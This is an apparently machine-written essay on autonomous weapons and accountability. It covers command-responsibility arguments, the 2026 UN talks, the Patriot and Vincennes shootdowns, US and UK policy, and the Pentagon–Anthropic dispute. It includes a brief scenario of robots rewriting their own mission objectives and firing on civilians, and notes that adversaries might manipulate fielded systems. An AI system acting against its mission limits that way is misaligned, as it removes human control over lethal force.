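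Roff makes a narrower legal argument in *Command Responsibility and Lethal Autonomous Robots*. In her scenario, set in 2034, several American robots rewrite their own mission objectives during an assault and fire on civilians and the few friendly troops nearby. Roff argues that command responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that the way learning machines work leaves the commanding officer with neither. She therefore rejects the view, which roboticists might hold, that the officer is responsible because somebody gave the robots permission to act. In her view, legal responsibility for violations would vanish from the battlefield.

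Roff rejects strict liability for commanders, which would make them guilty whatever they knew or did, because it would destroy a doctrine that depends on a commander's knowledge and failure to act. It would also weaken commanders' legal incentive to be careful, since a careful commander would be as guilty as a careless one.

Neither argument has much bearing on the Harpy, because its users know what it does and can choose where it does it. Sparrow and Roff are concerned with machines whose behaviour people cannot predict, and Roff's example is extreme because her robots change the mission itself. If the commander knew that they might do this, it seems strange to say that the commander lacked the relevant knowledge. The commander could not have known which civilians the robots would attack, but did know that nobody could predict their targets.

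The ICRC's position supports this reply. The ICRC holds that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if its functioning changes after activation so that the user cannot understand or predict its effects. The law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so on that view the wrong occurs when somebody sends the machine, before it has rewritten anything.

### Moving the blame to an earlier decision

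The Dutch councils gave a similar answer in 2015. They saw accountability shifting towards the commander who deploys the weapon, because that commander now makes the decisive human choice. They found no gap in accountability as long as people make informed decisions in the wider loop. A commander who received a weapon with no reliable account of its limits could hardly meet that condition.

Filler's argument in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* rests on foreseeability. The law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of the weapons they use, though it has never required the weapons to have intentions. If commanders cannot foresee the effects of a particular system in a particular place, they may not use it there, however sophisticated it is, and a simpler, more predictable weapon may be the better choice. Filler concludes that any accountability gap results from an institution's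 choice or negligence, since the institution decided to use a machine it did not understand.

He also separates traceability from accountability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct how a system reached its output, for instance from its logs, while accountability means that a person has to answer for the consequences. The commander remains responsible however good the logs are. Good logs can make accountability stricter, because they may record what information was available and which options the system rejected, whereas a frightened soldier may remember neither.

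Filler's comparison with a ship's captain is less helpful in a criminal court. If a ship collides with another through negligence while the captain is asleep, the US Navy may relieve the captain of command, since the captain is responsible for the ship at all times. Losing a command is a serious penalty, but it requires much less proof than a war crime conviction. Filler therefore answers Sparrow's question about fair blame better than Roff's question about legal guilt.

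Miller bases his definition of human control on command responsibility. Commanders are already responsible for forces whose individual shots they do not control, so he argues that meaningful human control should mean the control a responsible commander needs. The weapon's design must allow the commander to understand its abilities and limits, to restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and to investigate any unexpected action. If the weapon needs supervision to comply with the law, the commander must also be able to ensure that it stops attacking when it loses contact. This definition works well as a design standard and does not depend on courts treating weapons as subordinates.

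Another reply is that the critics expect too much of people. Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, argued in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees the world accurately, reasons well, is unaffected by fear or anger, and reliably acts as he intends. Psychological research gives little reason to think that such people exist, and combat makes real people worse at all of these things.

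Heller's argument is strong against the claim that only a human can comply with the law, but weaker as a defence of every machine that outperforms a tired soldier, because machines fail in their own ways. In Filler's example, an algorithm trained in cities learns to flag certain behaviour as hostile even though it is ordinary in the countryside, and it would make that mistake consistently wherever an army used it.

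The debate about blame also idealises humans, because people often assess the responsibility gap as if every wrongful death at human hands led to a conviction. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigation found that those involved had not known they were attacking a hospital. Honest human mistakes already cause many deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible, so autonomous weapons would create a new problem only if they made such deaths more common or harder to investigate.

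### A commander who knew the error rate and one who did not

The hypothetical coastal search can test these positions. The commander has read the test results and knows that the one-hour flight has a 63% chance of at least one wrong attack. The weapon destroys a delivery lorry and kills two people.

Responsibility for this decision clearly lies with the commander, who chose the odds and can explain why. If the search was likely to destroy six launchers that had been sinking merchant ships, the expected civilian harm might not have been excessive. If ten short flights would have worked equally well and allowed someone to check the results between them, the long search may have violated the duty of precaution. Sparrow's claim that it would be unfair to blame the commander seems wrong here, although the commander may have done nothing blameworthy.

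A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain, because a 63% chance is well short of virtual certainty and the commander had not aimed at the lorry. But suppose it was market day and the commander knew that there were eight times as many look-alikes as usual. The expected number of wrong attacks would rise from one to eight, and the chance of at least one would be more than 99.9%. The commander could no longer claim not to have known that the weapon would hit civilians. The prosecution would still have to prove that the commander knew the harm would be clearly excessive, but the statistic would establish most of the knowledge that Roff finds missing.

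Suppose that the commander did not know the error rate because nobody had tested the weapon against civilian lorries. Filler would say that the commander had no right to send it over an inhabited coast. Miller would ask why the commander had not sought the information. Both seem right, but the commander might still escape conviction for a war crime. Direct liability under the Rome Statute generally requires intent or knowledge, and this commander was only careless or reckless. The "should have known" standard covers carelessness, but it applies to command responsibility, which requires a crime by a subordinate.

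This gap is real but much narrower than the one Roff describes. National law can fill part of it. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the American armed forces, punishes dereliction of duty, even when it results from neglect. A tribunal that accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state for a war crime might also convict the commander of one.

Headquarters might instead have told the commander at sea that the weapon's error rate was 1% when it was really 3%. Miller thinks the blame could then fall on a higher commander who failed to train subordinates properly in the weapon's limits. The commander at sea might also be liable if he or she had reason to doubt the figure. Automation makes commanders depend more often on figures from others, because few can test software themselves. Filler warns that senior leaders may claim they lacked knowledge and control, which leaves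 people further down the chain accountable.

Sparrow's argument is strongest when nobody could have foreseen the error. Suppose that competent testers found a 1% error rate, but a new model of lorry arrived on the coast a week later and the software misidentified every one as a launcher. Miller accepts that the commander would probably not be liable for the first mistaken attack, which he compares to a satellite-guided bomb going astray because of an unexpected fault. The commander must then report and investigate the attack, and anyone who keeps using the weapon in the same way can no longer claim that the error was unforeseeable.

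This could happen more than once, although Miller says it can happen only "the first time". If a hundred weapons share the same software, all of them may make the same new mistake on the same morning, before anyone can investigate the first failure. An update or continued learning could also introduce new mistakes. An investigation may not find the cause, because, as Miller concedes, it is currently difficult or impossible to work out why some artificial intelligence acted as it did. In that case, he says, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

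An unforeseeable error by one guided bomb ends when the bomb lands. Foreseeability remains a good basis for blame with autonomous weapons, but it protects civilians only if commanders start with small deployments and wait for results before expanding them. Otherwise, a single mistake that Miller would excuse could kill a large number of people.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could settle some of these questions in advance. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set up a Group of Governmental Experts to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair said it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work. The report contains elements for a possible international instrument but does not specify whether the instrument should be binding.

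The July draft of the report already included several rules that bear on responsibility. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) highlights one of them, a ban on using these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. The draft also called for human judgement and control, tests in realistic and varied conditions, and systems that are predictable, traceable and explainable. A binding rule on testing would directly address the case of a commander with an untested weapon, because fielding the weapon would breach the rule even if it never hit anything.

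The ICRC considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, a limit that appeared in earlier drafts until negotiators removed it. This restriction would allow attacks on tanks and warships but not on a bus that carries soldiers for a morning.

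States also disagree about what they have accepted. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), an earlier draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to another UN transcript, Türkiye said the final report's references to judgement and control create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a commander could satisfy the text with a careful deployment decision, but supporters of control over individual attacks would want more.

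The report went to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, had called for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within one year.

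About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The Convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a large majority was not enough. Some formal meetings also had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The conference president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The parties will then decide whether the instrument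 is binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The agreement falls well short of the UN secretary-general's goal of concluding a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had supported in a General Assembly committee the month before.

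Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the Convention. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), it allows a state to propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Negotiations could then begin without consensus. But a protocol would bind only the states that joined it, and the opponents of binding rules include some of the largest arms producers.

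## Tactical decisions about finding and striking targets

Armed forces have automated engagements further than any other part of the chain of command. One reason is that people have already chosen the objective, the rules of engagement and the types of target, so the machine has a narrow task that it repeats many times. Testers can also run repeated trials of an engagement, unlike a decision to go to war, and count how often, for example, an interceptor hits an incoming missile.

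Horowitz (2025), a political scientist whose former Pentagon office rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, argues in *No Human-in-the-Loop Required, and Other Myths Dispelled* that these weapons are easiest to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. He can readily imagine software that accurately targets enemy ships or aircraft, but he thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could meet so many different situations. He is also wary of software that judges whether a particular person is a combatant.

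Jamming gives armies another reason to automate, because a remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy cuts its radio link. Russia deployed the V2U in February 2025, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). This loitering munition can reportedly find, select and attack targets without a link to an operator. When Ukraine attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, its operators still chose the targets, but their drones could adjust course by themselves after losing the signal.

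The most common argument for automation, though, is the shortage of time.

### Twenty seconds to stop a missile

An engagement has five steps:

1. detect an object and confirm that it is real;
2. identify it as hostile, friendly or civilian;
3. decide whether to attack;
4. fire;
5. assess the result, and attack again if necessary.

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, flying straight at the ship at 1 km per second. The missile will arrive in 20 seconds, and all five steps have to fit into that time.

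The remaining figures are invented but plausible. The radar needs four seconds to confirm the track. The interceptor launches one second after the command to fire. It flies at 1 km per second, like the missile, and must meet the missile at least 2 km from the ship, or the debris will hit the crew. The missile reaches that point after 18 seconds. The interceptor needs two seconds to get there, so it has to launch by second 16, and someone has to give the command by second 15. That leaves 11 seconds after the radar confirms the track to identify the object and decide whether to fire.

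In 11 seconds, a trained operator can read a label on a screen and press a button, but can do little to check whether the label is wrong. The crew also wants time for another shot if the interceptor misses. If assessing the first shot takes two seconds, the schedule changes as follows.

| Step | One shot | Time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and confirm | 0–4 s | 0–4 s |
| Identify and decide | 4–15 s | 4–5 s |
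| Launch delay | 15–16 s | 5–6 s |
| Interceptor flies out | 16–18 s | 6–13 s |
| Assess | Too late to matter | 13–15 s |
| Launch delay and second flight | None | 15–18 s |

A second shot reduces the time a person has to think from 11 seconds to one, but it also improves the defense. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of success and failures are independent, one shot lets 20% of missiles through and two shots let through 4%.

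Navies have therefore let machines fire on their own. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected American ships since 1980, normally works under an operator's direct control. According to Horowitz, the operator can switch on an automatic mode if more threats arrive than a person can handle, and the Navy has used this mode safely for decades. In that mode, the operator makes one decision for a whole period of danger and leaves the individual engagements to the gun. Supervision can work only if the operator notices an error and stops the gun before it fires. Two well-documented cases show how hard this can be even with more time.

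### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that combines a ground radar with missile launchers. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two coalition aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Between the two incidents, the pilot of an American F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to his aircraft. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, but hurt nobody.

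A British military board of inquiry reported in 2004 that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight matched the stored criteria. Those criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery also sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, but the Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and, believing that a missile was coming at them, fired in self-defence. The board found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats and not on spotting false alarms. It also thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

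In the case of the F/A-18, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not give an order to fire. The launchers were in automatic mode, so making them ready was enough to fire them.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published its task force's findings on Patriot in 2005. It blamed unreliable electronic identification, poor links between Patriot and other sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating in which crews learned to trust the software. Operating this way made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, apparently with success.

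Even a rare error can matter when friendly flights far outnumber enemy missiles, as they did here. Suppose Patriot had correctly recognised all nine missiles and misclassified only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 friendly flights. It would have produced an average of 4.1 false alarms alongside the nine correct ones, so about 31% of its alarms (4.1 of 13.1) would have concerned friendly aircraft. The error rate is invented, and many of the flights never came near a Patriot battery. But a crew told only that the software was right 99.99% of the time would trust an alarm far too much.

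John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that people are poor at watching a machine for rare failures, and that short training leaves them without the expertise to challenge it. A person was in a position to prevent the shot that killed the Tornado's crew, but had almost no information except the machine's incorrect output, so better attention alone would not have solved the problem.

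In a letter about new American rules for autonomous weapons, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would prevent these weapons from firing on American troops. He also warned that adversaries might deliberately trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

### The USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

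The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar data and displayed it to the crew. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared Aegis's recordings with what the crew had reported at the time. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and at least one reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

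The investigators thought the operator might have picked up that code from a military aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After someone called the contact an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit that identification. One officer said it might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged the remark. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, which the airliner did not answer. The investigation concluded that stress, a fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

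The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. That is 20 times the 11 seconds in the invented example, but he was also directing a surface battle at the time. He also had reason to fear waiting, because a year earlier two Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, which never fired in its own defence.

Aegis had recorded the aircraft's movements correctly, but the investigators still recommended changes to the displays, partly because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. A system that had drawn attention to the climb might have saved the airliner. It is less clear that a fully automatic system would have, because Aegis had not established that the contact was an airliner, and someone would still have had to decide what to do about an unidentified aircraft.

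The crew in Kuwait accepted a false classification from their system, while the crew of the Vincennes acted contrary to accurate data from theirs. Training operators to rely more on the software might have prevented the Vincennes disaster, but it would have made the one in Kuwait more likely. A better remedy for both would be an independent source of information, such as a second sensor or contact with airspace controllers, and enough time to use it.

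### What the American directive requires

Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let the people in charge exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but it does not specify how much time or information the person supervising a weapon must have. The government deliberately left "appropriate" flexible, explaining in a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service that the right level can differ between types of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon.

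The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every strike. Horowitz points out that it intentionally omits the phrase "human in the loop". He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that searches for its own target after launch and cannot be recalled. He regards the commander's decision to authorise force and the operator's decision to launch the missile as the human judgment that the directive requires.

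The Department of Defense does set other conditions. Testing must be realistic and include enemies who try to deceive the weapon. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. These conditions limit risk to an acceptable level, and the directive states that minimising failures does not mean never engaging a target.

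Many autonomous weapons also need senior review, with approval from three top officials before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. The deputy secretary may waive senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the department to notify it of any waiver.

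Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. Horowitz defends the second exemption by arguing that such weapons have existed for decades and that ordinary reviews are enough to make them safe. But the exemption would probably cover a system like Patriot, whose errors killed three allied airmen in two weeks. There is a good case for letting defensive weapons act quickly, but calling a weapon defensive is poor evidence that it is safe for other aircraft.

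The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon creates another difficulty because it lets the operator select a group of targets instead of a single one. Just Security describes a hypothetical case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. If they may, the operator has chosen the group, but software decides which tanks still belong to it.

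The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to an operator might avoid senior review, even if the operator approves nearly everything it recommends. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole AI-enabled "kill chain" as a weapon system. The kill chain is the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This proposal would fit the Patriot case well, because the fatal error there was in the classification, not in the missile.

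Outsiders know little about how the rules work in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed hardly anything about which weapons go through senior review. Congress has, however, ordered annual reports to its defence committees on approvals and deployments until 2029. Just Security found no reports that the United States authorises offensive weapons to act fully autonomously, but also no direct official denial. Some weapons operate with more human involvement than they technically need. The manufacturer Anduril said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack with its Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone.

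In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials in charge of ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Six had found risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Commanders would need that monitoring to learn, for example, that the software had started to misidentify a new model of lorry. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of more than 300. The Pentagon division that helps to teach the principles had permission for ten staff in 2023 and had filled three posts by February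 2026.

### Whether the Pentagon has dropped the requirement

In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo to speed up the military's adoption of AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, but later evidence suggests it did not. In March, the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current policy and dated the directive's latest update to January 2023. In June, Bloomberg also reported that the requirement was in force.

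The memo could still have weakened the requirement in practice. It ordered a new policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. Officials under pressure to move quickly may interpret "appropriate" loosely, which would be a serious change even though the rule would remain.

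On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and requires a review every year after that. By December, no revision seems to have been published or reported, but the directive may still have changed. The secretary must inform the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days, so they could learn of a revision before the public does.

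### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the military approved a new version of its joint doctrine for choosing targets but did not announce it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and described it that June in a report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future contrasts current practice, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the enemy's progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

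The same document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for compliance with the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix adds that automation is no substitute for human thinking. Such doctrine prepares an organisation for a change but does not authorise any particular weapon.

When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. These statements about current practice can be true alongside the doctrine, since the chapter is about the future. They are harder to reconcile with the Phalanx, unless the official did not count its automatic mode as AI or its shots as critical decisions. They are also not a legal guarantee, because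 the directive contains no such requirement.

Moving from human initiation to human monitoring would change what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator has to start an attack, inaction prevents it. An operator who only monitors has to notice a problem and act in time, so the attack goes ahead if that person is distracted or unsure. This may be the right default when a missile is 20 km away and hesitation would kill the crew, but the default should be not to fire when the target is a truck beside a fish market.

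### The British debate

Britain has left a similar question open. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence said there must be "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. If setting the limits is enough, software could choose individual targets within them.

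A House of Lords committee examined the policy in *Proceed with Caution* (2023). It wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. Without a definition, the committee argued, Britain could hardly make policy on these weapons or take a leading part in international talks. The government declined to adopt a definition, preferring to stay flexible as technology changed and to rely on existing law and its own principles.

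The government's objection has some merit, because a definition based on today's designs could soon fail to cover important weapons. But "context-appropriate" is as vague as the American "appropriate". A minister could truthfully tell Parliament that people were always involved, whether they had approved a strike on a particular truck or only marked a target area on a map.

The question has become more practical since the 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed a "digital targeting web" to link British sensors, decision-makers and weapons by 2027. The network could give an operator the second source of information that the Patriot crew lacked. It could also deliver possible targets faster than anyone can examine them, in which case the number of people available to check them would matter as much as the formal right to refuse.

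### Anthropic's refusal

The dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic concerned who decides when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them.

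The Pentagon wanted contracts that permitted any lawful use. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon reached an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. The Arms Control Association calls the measures against Anthropic unprecedented coercion.

A reasonable argument supports the Pentagon's position on contracts. Elected leaders and military commanders, not companies, answer for the use of force, and a supplier that can veto lawful operations might do so in the middle of a war. If a model is as unreliable as Amodei says, the directive's testing requirements should keep it out of autonomous weapons anyway.

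That last point depends on the tests being demanding and on officials not waiving the reviews. The developer may also know about failures that a buyer would take months to find. If the government's checks are weak, a contractual limit gives some protection, but it is fragile because the government can switch to another supplier. The dispute was partly about possible future uses. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any comparable model within autonomous weapons. Claude did assist operations in Iran, but such assistance can fall well short of selecting and attacking a target without human involvement.

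### What is known about the Minab school strike

During the 2026 war with Iran, a strike hit an elementary school next to a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the strike killed an estimated 120 children, and the Pentagon announced an investigation.

No published finding appears to establish that AI selected the school in Minab, failed to recognise it or played any other part in the strike, although critics of military AI often mention the case. Claude was on classified networks during the war, but that doesn't establish that AI was involved, because a targeting network can process thousands of objects without contributing to a particular mistake.

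Investigators would need to find out who or what put the building on the target list, how old the information was, and whether anyone checked it before the strike. If a person relied on an outdated map, the error could have happened without AI. If software produced the target and a person approved it within seconds, the case would support witnesses' warning to Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

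AI might also have helped to prevent such a strike. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software could compare targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This check might catch a school beside a naval base, provided the map is current and somebody has time to look at the warning.

### A minimum time to decide

One proposed safeguard is a minimum decision window, which would prevent a system from firing until an operator had seen the target for at least five seconds. This would stop operators from approving strikes as fast as they can press a button. It would also add a modest guarantee where international rules offer little. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that American and Russian negotiators at the 2026 UN talks got a requirement that a person verify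 AI-selected targets before a strike removed from the text, along with the words "predictably" and "reliably".

In five seconds, the missile travels 5 km, a quarter of the distance at which the ship's radar detected it. The crew still has 11 seconds to identify the missile and decide if it fires only once, but leaving time for a second shot would cut that to one second, which is too short. If each interceptor succeeds 80% of the time, the rule would increase the share of missiles that get through from 4% to 20%. The crew could avoid this by firing two interceptors at once, but would then use two against every missile and might run out sooner.

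If four missiles arrived together and the operator had to examine each for five seconds in turn, the operator could approve the first two shots at seconds 9 and 14. The third approval would come at second 19, four seconds after the deadline. If the rule let the operator approve the whole group at once, it would no longer ensure a separate look at each target.

American policy has moved towards faster defence. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memo on drone defences that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete their reviews of such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo speeds up approval of equipment and does not change the rules for firing it. Still, it addresses a risk that a minimum decision time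 does not, since people can die while a defender waits. But a fast defence can shoot down an airliner, or react to another automatic system before either side's leaders know what is happening.

The two historical cases only partly support a minimum decision time. A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado, because its course was about to change. But the Patriot crew that shot it down already had about a minute to decide, so a five-second minimum would have made no difference. The captain of the Vincennes had more than three minutes, but he received false reports throughout. Five more seconds with the same information would have done little to help the crew or the captain.

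In a strike on a launcher truck ashore, the commander can usually wait five seconds, but that is too short to find out whether there are people in the market beside it. A person can add most in decisions about targets on land, and a fixed window is too short for many of them. The same window does the most harm in defending against missiles, where a person can add least. It would be better to require a specific check, such as live video of the surroundings or confirmation from a separate sensor, with no time limit. The commander would have to accept that the launcher may drive away in the meantime.

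The crew cannot make such a check in the 20 seconds before a missile arrives, so it has to find out which civilian flights are due, agree safe routes with allied pilots and test its identification equipment before anyone switches the defences to automatic.

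## The strategic decision to go to war

A ship's crew has seconds to decide whether to shoot down a missile. The president, not the crew, has to judge whether the missile was the start of a war, a warning, or one battery commander's mistake, and whether to answer with force. When the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its captain made the tactical decision to fire in under four minutes. The governments in Washington and Tehran then made the strategic decision about how to respond, and neither turned the incident into a full-scale war.

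| | Tactical: striking one launcher | Strategic: going to war |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this truck a launcher, and should we hit it now? | Should the country fight, and for what end? |
| Law | Law of armed conflict | Law on resort to force, and the country's constitution |
| Evidence | Sensor data about an object, with many similar cases for testing | Intelligence about what other leaders intend, with few similar cases |
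| Defining success in advance | Mostly possible | Possible only in part, because aims conflict and change |
| Undoing an error | The commander can stop further attacks | The other side also has to stop |

A launcher is either destroyed or still working, so engineers can give software a clear goal and check the result. In the strait, the president may want safe shipping, few deaths, loyal allies and no wider war, and has to decide how much of one to give up for another. These aims can change during the fighting. In June 1950, the United States went to war in Korea to push back a North Korean invasion. That autumn, it decided to unify the peninsula by force, then gave up this aim after China intervened. By October, software still following the June objective would no longer have matched government policy, although it might have shortened the war.

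A mistaken decision to go to war is harder to reverse than a mistaken decision to use a particular weapon, although the deaths caused by either are permanent. A commander who learns that a weapon misidentifies lorries as launchers can stop using it that afternoon. If a president learns after a week of bombing that the first report was false, it may be impossible to end the war, because the other side has now suffered deaths and has its own reasons to continue.

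The evidence is also much thinner. In *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) expect governments to use machine learning, which finds patterns in data, to estimate how likely an attack is. They cite a study that used machine learning to detect changes in news coverage under authoritarian governments before armed conflicts. They leave open whether enough accurate historical data exists to train a reliable warning system.

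Even a good system would have trouble predicting an event as rare as an attack by a neighbour. Suppose it checks every day whether the neighbour is about to attack, and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a real attack comes once in 50 years, the system will produce about 18 false alarms for at most one correct alarm, so any given alarm would have roughly a 5% chance of being right. Testers could measure the false alarm rate by running the system in peaceful years, but they could hardly measure how often it would detect an attack by a neighbour that has never launched one.

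A leader could still combine the probability with the likely harm, and Deeks and colleagues suggest that software might help with such calculations. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is coming, *L* the lives that striking first would save if it is, and *W* the lives lost in a war started by mistake. Striking first reduces the expected number of deaths only if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*W*, or *p* > *W* / (*L* + *W*)

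If *L* is 10,000 and *W* is 50,000 (both invented figures), the leader would need to be more than 83% sure. But if 40,000 of the 50,000 dead would be foreigners and the government ignores them, *W* falls to 10,000 and the threshold falls to 50%. Software can calculate the threshold, but somebody has to decide whose deaths count. The law also prohibits some first strikes that would meet the threshold.

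### When a state may use force in self-defence

Under the United Nations Charter, a state may defend itself if an "armed attack" occurs. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice reserved that term for uses of force that are serious in their scale and effects. The United States disagrees and treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack.

Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, explains that a state's right to respond with force depends on the timing of the attack. A state may use force to halt an attack in progress. If the attack has ended but belongs to a wider campaign, the state may act to prevent the next one. Several scholars also accept a response to an imminent attack, though others dispute this. A merely possible attack gives no right to strike, so a government could not justify a strike with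 a forecast that its neighbour will probably attack within five years.

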